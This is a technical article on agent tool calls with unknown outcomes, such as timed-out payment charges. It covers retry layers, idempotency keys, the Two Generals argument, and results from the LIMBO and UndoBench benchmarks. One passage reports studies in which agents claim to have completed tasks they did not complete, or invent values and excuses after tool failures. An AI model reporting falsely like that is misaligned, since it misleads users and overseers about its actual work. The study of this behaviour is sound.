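# Unknown outcomes in AI agents' actions: when a reported failure hides a completed action

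## How an action can succeed and still be reported as failed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions. Agents charge cards, send email, open support tickets and deploy software by sending requests to other services over networks that sometimes lose messages. When no reply comes back, the agent may be unable to tell whether the action took effect, still will, or never will. This is called an unknown outcome. After a card charge with an unknown outcome, an agent that assumes failure and tries again may charge the customer twice, while one that assumes success and moves on may never collect the payment.

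Engineers of distributed systems, which are programs whose parts run on separate computers, met this problem decades ago and built remedies into the services themselves. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) observes that agents face the same ambiguity but don't get those remedies by default.

### Model, harness, tool and service

The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act. The harness is the part of the surrounding software that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only writes a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. A tool is an operation the model can request, and it often relies on a service, such as a payment processor,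 running on a machine the agent's developer does not control.

A read is a call that only looks something up. A write is a call meant to cause a side effect, a lasting change outside the agent such as a charge, an email or a deployment. The harness also keeps the record, the history of the agent's actions and the results returned, and the model infers the state of the world from it. If the harness enters "request timed out", the model has only those words to go on unless it makes another call.

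### A renewal that times out

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, gives the example of a subscription renewal. The payment gateway commits a charge of 1,200, but the reply is lost, and a standard retry charges the account a second time.

I'll use a slightly longer version of that case throughout. An agent has to renew a customer's subscription by charging $1,200 to the customer's card and then emailing a receipt. The harness waits 30 seconds for a response to the charge call, receives none, and reports a timeout to the model.

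The agent does not know whether the charge went through, and its next step depends on the answer. If the charge succeeded, the customer should get the receipt, and a second charge would be a billing error. If it failed, the agent would be emailing a false receipt that it could not recall.

### Where the path can break

When all goes well, the model writes a request containing the subscription's identifier and the amount to charge. The harness turns this into a network message, sends it and starts a timer. The network carries the message to the payment service, which checks it and commits the charge, that is, stores it durably. The service then sends a reply, which the network carries back to the harness. The harness saves the reply in the record, and the model reads it and goes on to the email.

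*Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, a 1984 paper by Birrell and Nelson, described much the same chain for a technique that lets a program run a procedure on another machine as though it were local. They wanted remote calls to behave as much like local ones as possible. A tool call also looks like a local call, with a request going out and an answer coming back. It differs when something goes wrong, because the caller, the network and the service can each fail while the others keep running.

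The request can fail before the service executes anything, for example because the harness cannot find the service's address or the network drops the request. The service has not made a charge at that point, and it won't make one later if the request never arrives.

An interruption during execution can leave an action partly complete. For example, a subscription renewal that involves several changes may stop after storing the charge but before moving the end date. In one of the faults in Li's experiments, the service executes the first half of a batch and the caller gets a timeout.

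If the charge commits but the reply is lost, the customer has paid and the harness has no confirmation. This is a lost acknowledgement, and Sah and colleagues built their main experiment around it.

The reply can also reach the harness and still go missing, because the harness crashes before saving it. After a restart, the record holds a request to charge $1,200 and no result, just as it would if the network had lost the reply. A better network would not help, nor would a faster payment service. This fault lies in the agent's own software. (The benchmark's list of break points has a fifth entry, a failure during the action meant to undo an earlier one, such as a refund.)

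Sometimes the request is just slow, and the charge goes through after the harness has stopped waiting. This is called a late commit. In one of Li's simulated faults, the write completes 90 seconds after the caller sends it, which in the renewal would be a minute after the timeout. In another, the delay varies from 40 seconds to two hours.

The agent cannot tell these cases apart by reading the error message more closely. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) lists three possible explanations for a timed-out call: it failed before execution, it is still running, or it finished but its result does not yet appear in a later read. Li designed the test environment to return the same error, byte for byte, whether or not the service had executed the request.

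### A timeout measures the caller's wait

A timeout error usually comes from the caller's own clock, not from the service. gRPC, a widely used framework for remote calls, lets a client set a deadline for how long it will wait. The client and server determine separately whether the call succeeded, and their results may differ. With a 30-second deadline, for example, a payment service can finish a charge at second 29 and record a success, but if its reply arrives at second 31, the client has already recorded a failure. gRPC's *Status Codes* warns that, for operations that change a system's state, the deadline error may be returned even if the operation completed.

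Giving up on a call does not reliably stop the work either. In Microsoft's version of the framework, the server aborts the underlying web request when the deadline passes and raises a cancellation signal, but the call keeps running on the server. Work can also continue after a timeout under the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to services that many agents use to reach their tools. Under the protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a sender whose timeout expires should cancel the request and stop waiting. The server should then stop processing, but it may ignore the cancellation if the work is already complete or cannot be cancelled. The notice may also arrive too late.

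The same rules recommend that the client ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled a request. This is reasonable for a search query, but for the renewal, the client could ignore a confirmation that arrived a second late, the only message that would have shown that the $1,200 charge went through.

A longer timeout would catch more of these slow replies, and may be worthwhile for some services, but it would not remove the ambiguity. Birrell and Nelson's remote procedure calls had no time limit. The caller waited as long as the other machine kept answering periodic probes. If that machine crashed or the network failed, the caller could still get an exception, and could not tell from it which of the two had happened or whether the procedure had run.

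### Rejections and false successes

Most web services reply over HTTP, and the three-digit status code in each response often shows whether a request that returned an error did anything. *Advanced error handling*, a guide for developers from the payment company Stripe, separates errors in the content of a request from network errors and faults on Stripe's own servers. Its rules give roughly the following results for the renewal.

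| What comes back from the charge call | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|
| 400 for invalid parameters, 401 for an invalid access key, or 429 for too many requests | Execution never began, so this request charged nobody |
| 409, because another request with the same idempotency key is still executing | A charge may be on its way |
| 500, a fault on the server | Unknown: the charge may exist despite the error |
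| No response, because the connection closed or the wait ran out | Unknown: the service may never have received the request, or may have executed it |

A definite rejection is the service's own response to the request, so the agent can correct the parameters, or slow down, and send the charge again without risking a duplicate. But the rejection applies only to that request. If a first attempt timed out and a second returned a 400, the outcome of the first is still unknown.

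The same error code can rule out execution in one service but not in another. In Li's simulated services, a 503 (service temporarily unavailable) always means that nothing executed. Stripe lists 503 alongside 500 as a server error. gRPC's documentation recommends a retry in most cases after its similar "unavailable" status, but cautions that repeating an operation is not always safe. The meaning depends on the tool contract, which is what the service guarantees about a call, so an agent that relies on general knowledge of status codes may get it wrong.

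The opposite error also occurs, when a reply signals success but the action did not happen. The *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), a set of software components for agents, includes a check for replies that have the success code, 200, but a body reading "Service under maintenance". Agents often treat such a reply as a valid answer. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a partial version, in which a service returns 200 after completing only some of the changes. If the renewal agent trusted either reply, it could email a receipt for a payment that never took place or a subscription that was never extended.

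An agent can report a false success even when the service did nothing to cause it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that say they completed a task when the system's state shows they did not. For example, an agent may say it submitted a return request when no return exists.

How clearly a tool's response signals failure strongly affects what agents do next. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that, depending on the prompt, agents responded to between 10% and 25% of tool failures by stating a value they did not have or making up an excuse for not giving it. Almost all of the difference depended on whether the response was marked as a failure. Agents that could see the mark reported the failure honestly.

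That is encouraging for false successes, which better labelling should reduce, but it helps less with a timeout. The harness marks the charge call as failed, and the model in good faith tells the customer that the payment did not go through, although $1,200 leaves the account that day. Honest reporting would prevent this only if the harness labelled the result "unknown".

### At most once, at least once, exactly once

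Programmers describe these situations by how many times an operation may have run. Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide* uses the term "call semantics" for what a client can assume about that number, and gives three alternatives.

At-most-once means that the operation runs once or not at all. A harness that sends the charge only once gets this result, as long as nothing else duplicates the message, but some customers never pay. At-least-once means that the operation runs one or more times. Sending the charge repeatedly until the harness gets an answer is meant to ensure this, but some customers pay twice. Exactly-once means that the charge happens one time, which is what the customer and the company both want.

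The terms come from early work on remote calls. Spector's *Performing Remote Operations Efficiently on a Local Computer Network* (1982) classed operations by the guarantee that held when the network lost packets: "maybe" (zero or one times), "at-least-once" or "only-once". It showed that most of these guarantees weakened further if a machine crashed. Two years later, Birrell and Nelson guaranteed that a call that returned had run exactly once. A call that ended in an exception had run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which". This guarantee is now called at-most-once, and the exception corresponds to the renewal agent's timeout.

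"Exactly-once" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to messages or to their effects. Spector distinguished ensuring that an operation is performed from ensuring that a message arrives. Exactly-once delivery would mean that the payment service receives the request once, but the service might then crash before making the charge. Exactly-once effect means that the intended side effect occurs once, however many requests are sent.

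Repeated delivery does no harm if the receiver can recognise and discard the copies. Birrell and Nelson's system retransmitted a packet until it got an acknowledgement, and the receiving machine used an identifier in each call to detect duplicates. Payment services today do something similar with idempotency keys, which are identifiers that let a service recognise a repeated write. Without such a check, an agent that makes no mistake can still cause a double charge. In redelivery, one of the faults Li describes, the agent sends a write once but the network delivers it twice. The service executes both copies, and the agent sees an ordinary success.

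The agent's count of its calls is also unreliable, because software between the model and the service may resend a request without reporting it to the model. Stripe's client libraries, for example, can retry automatically. When grading an agent, Sah and colleagues therefore distinguish between the request sent, the change the service committed, and the result the task required. In the renewal, the harness might send two requests, the service might commit one charge of $1,200, and the subscription might still lapse because the end date never moved. The two requests would suggest a duplicate charge and the single charge would suggest success, but the customer would have paid without getting the renewal.

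## What a timeout does and does not tell the agent

When the renewal agent's charge call times out, the agent learns only that no reply arrived within 30 seconds, not what happened to the $1,200 charge. Li sorts the possibilities into five outcome states: absent, committed, late, partial and duplicated. The table applies these states to the renewal, assuming that a late charge commits 90 seconds after the harness sends the request and that the service's list of charges is always up to date.

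| Outcome state | What happens in the renewal | What the agent sees | Charges listed at 60 seconds | Charges listed at 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The service never makes the charge | Timeout | None | None |
| Committed | The charge goes through, but the reply never arrives | Timeout | One | One |
| Late | The charge goes through after 90 seconds | Timeout | None | One |
| Partial | The charge goes through, but the subscription's end date does not move | Timeout | One | One |
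| Duplicated | The network delivers the request twice, and the service charges the card both times | Success | Two | Two |

The timeout is consistent with four of the five states. Checking the list of charges after a minute narrows the possibilities to two. An empty list could mean absent or late, and a single charge could mean committed or partial. A late charge would have appeared by the two-minute mark, but the agent can't tell that two minutes was long enough because it doesn't know the 90-second figure.

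### Observation equivalence

Li calls two outcome states observation-equivalent if the agent cannot tell them apart from what it has seen so far. The response o must be equally likely in both states s and s′, so that P(o | s) = P(o | s′), and every read the agent makes before the effect becomes visible must return the same result in both.

The phrase "before the effect becomes visible" matters because some services show changes only after a delay, called the visibility lag. If the lag is λ, a read at time t shows only the effects that committed before t − λ. In the table the lag is zero, so the agent can tell absent from committed at its first read but can't tell absent from late until second 90. If the list of charges instead ran two minutes behind, a charge that committed at second 5 would stay invisible until second 125, and one that committed at second 90 until second 210. If the service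 offers no way to look up charges, the states look alike indefinitely.

So observation equivalence is usually temporary, and how long it lasts depends on the service and the network. A more capable model can make better use of the reads it has, but it can't make a lagging list update sooner.

If a timeout is equally likely whether or not the charge went through, it should not change the agent's estimate of the odds that the customer has paid. With real services, a timeout is probably more likely in one case than the other. An overloaded payment gateway might time out mostly on requests it never started, in which case a timeout would be some evidence that the customer has not paid. An agent could reasonably use that evidence, but if it always retried because of it, some customers would still pay twice.

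An older technical definition of "know", from *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), applies to computers and doesn't use probabilities. A processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation in which the processor would have the same view, which may include everything it has observed so far. By this definition, the renewal agent does not know that the charge failed if any possible course of events, however unlikely, produces the same record and includes a charge.

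Knowledge in this sense also depends on what the processor retains. Halpern and Moses point out that a processor can forget what it once knew if its view includes only its current state, because different histories can lead to the same state. An agent could forget in a similar way if its harness shortens a long record. If the shortened version mentions the charge request but leaves out the confirmation, the agent no longer knows whether the charge went through.

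### Server errors, half-finished batches and empty searches

An HTTP 500 leaves the same doubt as a timeout, because the server can store the charge and then fail while preparing its reply. In both cases, the agent cannot tell whether the charge was stored until it makes a read that can show it.

A batch is harder to check because the agent has to choose the right query. In one of Li's tasks, the agent has to record four database changes by inserting four rows in a single call. The database inserts them one at a time, so a failure halfway leaves two rows in place. The query tool is always up to date, so a query for all four rows would show exactly which are missing. If the agent queries only the first row and finds it, the batch could be partial or complete. A query for only the last row would return nothing after a partial insert, just as it would if no rows had been inserted. Similarly,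 an agent that finds the $1,200 renewal charge and sends the receipt has not checked whether the subscription's end date moved.

The success reply establishes that a redelivered charge took effect, so it does not count as an unknown outcome. But no error prompts the agent to check for a second charge. If it checked the list of charges anyway, it would find two, and could only arrange a refund because the customer would already have paid twice.

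Finally, suppose that the charge succeeds but the call to email the receipt times out. Ten seconds later the agent searches the Sent folder and finds nothing. In Li's simulated mail service a message can take up to two minutes to appear there, so the empty result doesn't show whether the email went out, is still on its way, or never left. A search can also miss a sent email because of its wording, since the simulated search tools return a record only if it contains every term in the query. Some services offer a more reliable way to check. The ticket service, for example, has a search index that can lag by two minutes, but it also has a list of recent tickets that doesn't lag.

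"Not found" is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and colleagues contrast it with an authoritative lookup, which reads the internal state of the original operation and can show whether it is still pending. In their simulator, this lookup returns "not executed" only after the operation has ended without any effect and can no longer commit, so the agent can safely send the request again. Few of the reads an agent would normally use, such as a search or a list of recent items, provide this guarantee.

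### The Two Generals argument

Sending more messages can't make both sides certain if the network may lose messages, even if the service confirms the charge, the harness confirms that it received the confirmation, and so on. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the argument for this in 1975 as a story about two groups of gangsters, and Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*, gave it its current name, the Two Generals.

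Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. Halpern and Moses's version of the argument rests on four premises.

1. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will attack with him.
2. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.
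3. They have no plan to begin with, so if no message ever gets through, neither attacks.
4. Each general follows a fixed rule, which tells him what to do given the messages he has sent and received and the time on his clock.

Suppose that some plan works, and that it needs five messages to arrive before the attack. The general who sends the fifth message gets no answer to it. He has seen the same things whether or not the messenger arrives, so by premise 4 he attacks in either case. By premise 1, the other general must then attack in either case too, so the plan would work with only four messages. The same reasoning removes the fourth message, then the third, and eventually all of them. The generals would then have to attack without any message getting through, which premise 3 excludes, so no such plan can exist.

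The result holds even if every messenger arrives safely, because any messenger could have been captured. Sending a hundred messengers with the same message would make failure very unlikely, but the general who sent them would still not be certain. Halpern and Moses assume for simplicity that the generals follow fixed rules, but note that their results extend to rules that involve chance. This extension is relevant to language models, which often give different answers to the same input.

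### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the failure in terms of what the generals would need to know. When the first message arrives, general B knows that A wants to attack. When B's reply arrives, A knows that B knows. B does not yet know that the reply arrived, so B does not know that A knows this. Each message that gets through adds at most one level of this knowledge about what the other general knows, and the generals need every level.

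A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Eφ means that everyone in the group knows the fact φ, and E²φ means that everyone knows Eφ, then common knowledge is

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on.

Common knowledge is easy to create when people are in the same room. When a father tells his children something while they are all together, each child sees the others hear it. If he tells each child privately, they may all know it without any of them knowing that the others do. Messages between computers are more like the private conversations.

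Halpern and Moses prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, the attack is common knowledge between them. They also prove that messages cannot create common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed. More exactly, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would also have been common knowledge had no messages arrived by then, with the same starting conditions and clock readings. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, even without messages. But the generals can plan an attack only by messenger, so the attack cannot become common knowledge and they never attack.

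In the renewal, this means that the agent and the payment service cannot reach full mutual certainty about the charge, however many messages they exchange, because whichever side sends the last message gets no confirmation that it arrived.

### Why the renewal can still work

The argument rules out only a guarantee that two parties will act together, each certain of the other, when any message between them may go missing. The divisions need that guarantee because one that attacks five minutes before the other is destroyed. The renewal doesn't need it. The charge and the receipt both have to happen, but the agent can wait until it knows about the charge before it sends the receipt, and a short delay does no harm.

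What the renewal needs is for the charge to happen once and for the agent to find out. If the service can recognise repeats, the harness can get there by persistence:

- The harness puts an identifier on the charge request and keeps sending the same request until a reply arrives.
- The service executes the first copy to reach it and stores the result under the identifier.
- When another copy arrives, the service returns the stored result and does not charge the card again.

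If the network drops the first request, a later copy makes the charge. If the network drops the reply, a later copy retrieves the result. If the first request is slow, whichever copy arrives first makes the charge and the other has no effect. The service still has no confirmation that its last reply arrived, like the general who sent the last messenger, but this uncertainty affects only its decision about how long to keep the identifier.

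This gives an exactly-once effect without common knowledge, provided that the network eventually lets a request and a reply through, the harness keeps trying, and the service still has the identifier when a repeated request arrives. If the network stays down, the agent can still promise that its repeats won't cause a second charge, but it can't say whether the charge has happened or promise that it will.

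Both sides also have to follow the same rule about identifiers before anything goes wrong. Halpern and Moses allow for this kind of shared knowledge, which processors have from the moment they join a system, and compare it to what every licensed driver knows about a red light. For a payment, a tool contract can supply this knowledge. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker forms of common knowledge, for actions that have to happen eventually or within a fixed time of each other, and show that these are attainable in many practical cases.

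Without a way to recognise repeated requests, the agent has to read the current state to check whether its action completed, and Li proves that checking alone cannot always prevent a duplicate.

### LIMBO, a benchmark for unknown outcomes

Li built a benchmark called LIMBO to measure what agents do in these situations and ran it in September 2026. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In the standard version, only billing and one of the four social platforms accept idempotency keys. An agent can always read a current list of charges, but one social platform's list of posts can lag by three minutes, and another platform has no list.

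The agents work on twelve kinds of task, with details such as names and amounts varying between instances. One is a subscription upgrade, which requires a charge, a database update and an email, and is almost the same as the renewal. The longest involves about ten writes across five services. Every instruction ends with a request that each action happen exactly once. Besides using the services' own tools, an agent can wait, which moves a simulated clock forward, or ask a human operator about any write that returned an error. The operator looks up the write's true state and answers after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, the agent files a report, in which it can list operations whose outcome it is unsure of.

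During a task, the benchmark makes a chosen write go wrong in one of twelve ways.

| What the agent sees | What happened, with one fault mode for each possibility |
|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing executed; the write committed; it commits after 90 seconds; it commits after 40 seconds to two hours |
| HTTP 500 | Nothing executed; the write committed |
| Timeout on a batch | Half of the batch committed |
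| Success | The service executed the write twice |
| Temporary 503, rate limit, lasting outage, or rejection because a field has a new name | Nothing executed, in all four modes |

The four modes in the last row are ordinary failures with clear messages. They help show whether an agent can still finish its work when a retry or a correction is safe. This matters because an agent could avoid causing duplicates through retries by never retrying anything.

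LIMBO keeps an effect ledger, a list of every effect that actually occurred, which the agents never see. The grading program compares this ledger and the final state of the services with what the task required. A task succeeds if all the required effects are in place at the end and the agent has not damaged unrelated records. Exactly-once success also requires that no required effect occurred too many times along the way. Grading only the final state would miss a double charge if the agent later refunded one of the payments, but LIMBO still counts it against the agent because the customer did pay twice for a while.

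Li tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft, from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to smaller and older models such as GPT-4.1. All nine ran in a minimal harness that does little more than pass tool calls back and forth. Some also ran in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Other experiments changed the tool contract so that every write not already safe to repeat could accept an idempotency key, or added software that retried, checked or waited on the agent's behalf. The study included 25,930 graded episodes, each an attempt at a task. Models and harnesses faced the same faults in the same simulated worlds, so the differences between them are not due to some getting easier cases.

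### Could the agents tell the difference?

The benchmark depends on agents having no hint of whether a timed-out write committed. Li made the responses identical in both cases and advanced the simulated clock by the same amount, but a simulator can leak information in ways its designer did not foresee. So Li also compared the agents' behaviour in pairs of worlds that differed only in whether the write had committed.

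The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of 136 such pairs. Because a model may act differently on two runs of the same task, Li also compared repeated runs of a single world, where the first actions agreed in 82% of 272 pairs. The agents were therefore no less consistent across the two kinds of world than within one. Li also compared how often the agents chose each action in the two kinds of world. The distributions differed by 0.07 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), as expected if the labels "committed" and "not committed" were shuffled at random.

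A sample of this size could miss a slight leak. The test covers only the first action, which is the right place to stop because that action is often a read, and an agent that has read an up-to-date list is supposed to be able to tell whether the write committed.

### What LIMBO can't measure

The services are simulations, although Li modelled their rules on those of real ones. Because the benchmark causes the faults deliberately, its duplicate rates describe only what agents do after a fault. Estimating how often a real customer would pay twice would also require knowing how often real services fail and in which of these ways. Li also chose the spread of delays, from 40 seconds to two hours, and the results for waiting depend on that choice. The human operator is more reliable than most, since it answers truthfully every time in the standard setup.

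The tasks are short to medium in length, so the benchmark provides little evidence about agents that work for days and may lose track of earlier actions. The thousands of episodes are also based on only twelve task templates, which makes them less informative than the same number of unrelated tasks, so Li widens the margins of error. GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned episodes in the main experiment, so Li reports its results separately and leaves them out of the combined figures.

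Li preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before the main experiment began. Li added several parts later and labels them exploratory, including the experiments with idempotency keys on every write, the comparison of different waiting times, and the test without the "exactly once" instruction. Li also later added the analysis that separates faults an immediate read can resolve from faults it cannot. The paper's main conclusion about when the model matters and when the tool contract does relies on this analysis. In the preregistered analysis, which pooled the two groups of faults, the choice of model accounted for only 9% of the explained variation in duplicates.

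## How retries duplicate actions

If the acknowledgement is lost, the customer's card still has only one charge of $1,200. A second charge appears only if something sends the request again. The model can resend it by repeating its tool call. Several programs between the model and the payment service can also resend it, and some of them do so without adding anything to the record.

### Where repeated requests come from

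Developers usually reach a service through a client library, which handles the network connection, and many libraries retry by default. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes new opt-in settings, which will later become the default, for the libraries that connect programs to Amazon's cloud. With these settings, a library makes up to three attempts. After a network timeout or an HTTP 500, which it treats as temporary faults, it waits at most 50 milliseconds and tries again. The calling program receives only a success or the final error. If a payment library worked this way and the reply to its first request were lost, the customer would pay twice and the harness would record a single success.

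Setting the number of retries to zero may not switch them all off. According to *Retries and Resilience*, the database company Pinecone's guide to its library, this setting limits administrative calls to one attempt, but some calls to the data itself still get four.

Under the HTTP standard, clients should not automatically repeat a request unless they have reason to think that a repeat is safe, but some do so anyway. In a 2016 draft on retrying HTTP requests, Nottingham reported that clients and the intermediaries between client and server retry inconsistently, and arguably against the spirit of the standard.

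The harness often has its own retry loop around the library. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for building agents from small language models, by default retries a tool up to three times if it fails with a recoverable error.

Queues also cause duplicates. A queue typically keeps a job until a worker confirms that it has finished, and if the confirmation is lost, the queue sends out the same job again. In Li's tests of redelivery, the six strongest models produced a duplicate in 74% of episodes, and most of the weaker ones did about as badly, because none of them had an error to react to. A process that restarts after a crash may also repeat a step whose result it had not saved.

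Finally, the model may read "request timed out" and call the tool again. No setting determines how often it does this. Liu and colleagues found that two GPT models retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when the prompt listed retrying as the first option. The difference appeared mainly on two of the four tasks. The model may also word the new request differently or give it a new identifier, so the service may not recognise it as a repeat.

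### Three layers of three attempts

Suppose that the library makes up to three attempts each time the harness calls it, that the harness calls it up to three times for each tool call, and that the model makes the tool call up to three times before giving up. For one renewal, the payment service can then receive

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

When several layers retry, the maximum number of attempts is the product of the attempt limits at each layer. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives the example of five layers with three tries each, which can put 243 times the normal load on a failing database at the bottom. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gets 64 attempts from only three layers because it allows three retries after each first attempt, or four attempts per layer. A setting of "three" can mean three attempts in total or three retries after the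 first, and in a three-layer stack the second meaning raises the maximum from 27 to 64.

Twenty-seven requests need not produce 27 charges. If the service executes every request it receives, and each reply has an independent chance p of going missing, the expected number of charges with a limit of n requests is

1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹.

When one reply in a hundred goes missing, customers are charged an average of about 1.01 times, whether the limit is three attempts or 27. About one customer in a hundred pays twice, and hardly anyone pays three times. The limit matters when replies keep going missing, as when the service stores each charge and then crashes while preparing its answer. Every attempt then adds a charge, and 27 charges of $1,200 would take $32,400 from the customer.

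Agent harnesses already stack retries in this way. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists three places that may each retry a failed request to the language model. The paper's own harness can try a request three times in each of six rounds, for a total of up to 18 tries. Repeated requests to a model waste time and money, but the same structure around a payment tool could send 18 charges. The paper proposes that no layer should retry a failure that another layer has already retried, and notes that its own harness does not yet follow this rule.

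Each limit looks reasonable to the people who set it. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that the standard advice from cloud providers assumes one caller and one service. The library's programmers want it to survive a dropped connection, and the harness's programmers want theirs to survive a failing tool. The error that the library returns to the harness may look the same after three attempts as after one. The service may have received nine requests by the time the model reads a single line about a timeout.

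Amazon and Google both advise against retrying at several layers. Retrying at only one layer would cut the 27 requests to three, but even two requests can cause a double charge.

### What exponential backoff does

Exponential backoff means waiting longer after each failed attempt. For a passing fault, AWS sets the wait before each retry to

random number between 0 and 1 × min(20 seconds, 50 milliseconds × 2ʳ),

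where r is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the next, and so on. The random factor, known as jitter, prevents clients that failed at the same moment from all coming back at the same moment.

This is meant to protect the service from overload. In Google's example, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later along with 10,100 new ones, so it then rejects 200, then 300, and may eventually crash. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) studies such retry storms, in which the extra work from retries keeps a service too slow to answer even after the original burst has ended.

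Backoff doesn't prevent a retry from duplicating a charge that has already gone through. If the payment service commits the charge at second 5 and the reply is lost, the customer pays twice whether the library resends the request at second 30 or after half an hour. Backoff may still reduce the number of unknown outcomes, because a less crowded service times out less often.

Limits on the total volume of retries also do little to stop a single charge from being duplicated. Under the AWS settings, each client starts with 500 tokens and each retry after a transient error uses 14, so 35 retries can fail before the library blocks one, far more than an isolated timeout would trigger.

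A retry can also cause a duplicate when nothing is broken. Amazon Builders' Library recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the timeout so that 99.9% of calls finish within it. Repeating a read that timed out does little harm. But if a payment client used that setting and repeated every timed-out charge without an idempotency key, about one customer in a thousand would pay twice.

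### Retries that happen below the model

Li measured how automatic retries affect agents that might otherwise have been careful. In one of LIMBO's conditions, software beneath the model retried any call that ended in a timeout, server error or rate limit, up to three times with exponential backoff. Across four models, adding these retries reduced exactly-once success from 72% to 50% of the episodes that contained a fault.

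| Model | Exactly-once success without automatic retries | With automatic retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 51% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 59% | 48% |

Automatic retries hurt the better models more, because their advantage came largely from checking whether a write had gone through before sending it again. When an acknowledgement was lost and the write was unsafe to repeat, the automatic retry created a duplicate before the model saw any error. The model then usually received a success response and had no reason to check.

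Task success stayed at about 100%, and other measurements improved. The average number of tool calls fell from 8.7 to 6.6, and the average episode length fell from 1.7 to 0.7 simulated minutes. The agents also used about 30% fewer tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge. An engineer who compared the two versions without counting side effects would probably pick the one that double-charges more customers.

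The extra duplicates came from automatically retrying errors that left the outcome unknown. When Li restricted automatic retries to codes 429 and 503, which in LIMBO mean the action was not executed, each model's duplicate rate was the same as with no automatic retries.

### UndoBench: faults before, during and after the change

Sah and colleagues wanted to separate an agent's ability to do a task from its ability to recover when something goes wrong. UndoBench therefore runs each task twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. An agent that fails the normal run was never going to succeed in the faulty one, so its failure there is no evidence about recovery. The main measure leaves those pairs out:

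conditional recovery = pairs in which both runs succeeded ÷ pairs in which the normal run succeeded.

The main study tested agents on 12 workflows, including a subscription renewal and an international wire transfer. It paired normal runs with faulty ones, in which the fault was always a lost acknowledgement. A faulty run succeeded only if it reached the goal with no duplicate or missing effects. Across 2,880 pairs, agents succeeded in 83.54% of the normal runs, but conditional recovery was only 46.72%.

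The agents in this study ran on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. In the naive-retry trials, a fixed policy repeated any failed call up to three times with exponential backoff. This produced duplicates in 512 of 960 trials, or 53.33%. Because the policy decided when to retry, this rate doesn't estimate how often a model would choose to. The rate also depends heavily on which services the benchmark includes. Five workflows, such as paging an on-call engineer, had no protection against repeats, and all 400 of their trials ended in a duplicate. A database migration produced no duplicates because the database rejected the second attempt.

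When Sah and colleagues also attached an idempotency key to every write, conditional recovery on the renewal rose from 40% to 100%. But the overall duplicate rate fell only to 45.42%, because just three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognised the keys. Overall recovery rose from 42.77% under naive retry to 53.49%, but with so few workflows, that difference could be due to chance.

Another method kept a local journal of the writes it had sent. The journal recorded that a charge request had gone out but not whether the service had executed it, so in most workflows the method retried. It did little better than naive retry, with 43.89% recovery and duplicates in 51.67% of trials. The method was a deliberately restricted version of a larger system and could not query services or undo changes, so the result is weak evidence against journal-based systems that can.

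Commercial models did not solve the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together succeeded in 79.20% of normal runs. Under naive retry, however, their conditional recovery was only 21.48%, and 58.44% of trials produced duplicates. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise idempotency keys, the same two models recovered in 97.24% of the pairs that counted and caused no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures were invalid model responses before any tool call.

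The timing of the fault also made a large difference. When the fault came before the service had changed anything, naive retry with the commercial models recovered in 78.44% of the relevant pairs and caused no duplicates. In four multi-step workflows, the benchmark could also interrupt the change halfway. The table gives conditional recovery for those four.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Reply lost after the change |
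|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys, where supported | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Local journal | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check before retrying | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

If nothing has changed yet, a retry has nothing to duplicate, and the more elaborate methods add nothing. A half-finished change is much harder to repair. In the Git workflow, for example, the interrupted attempt left a lock file behind that made the next attempt fail. Checking first rescued only the cloud deployment, where a lookup showed that the new service already existed and the agent could go on to the next step. (Sah and colleagues added the checking method after the main study.)

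Each faulty run in UndoBench contained only one fault, so the benchmark does not test what happens when replies keep going missing and retries at several layers multiply.

### When retrying is the right response

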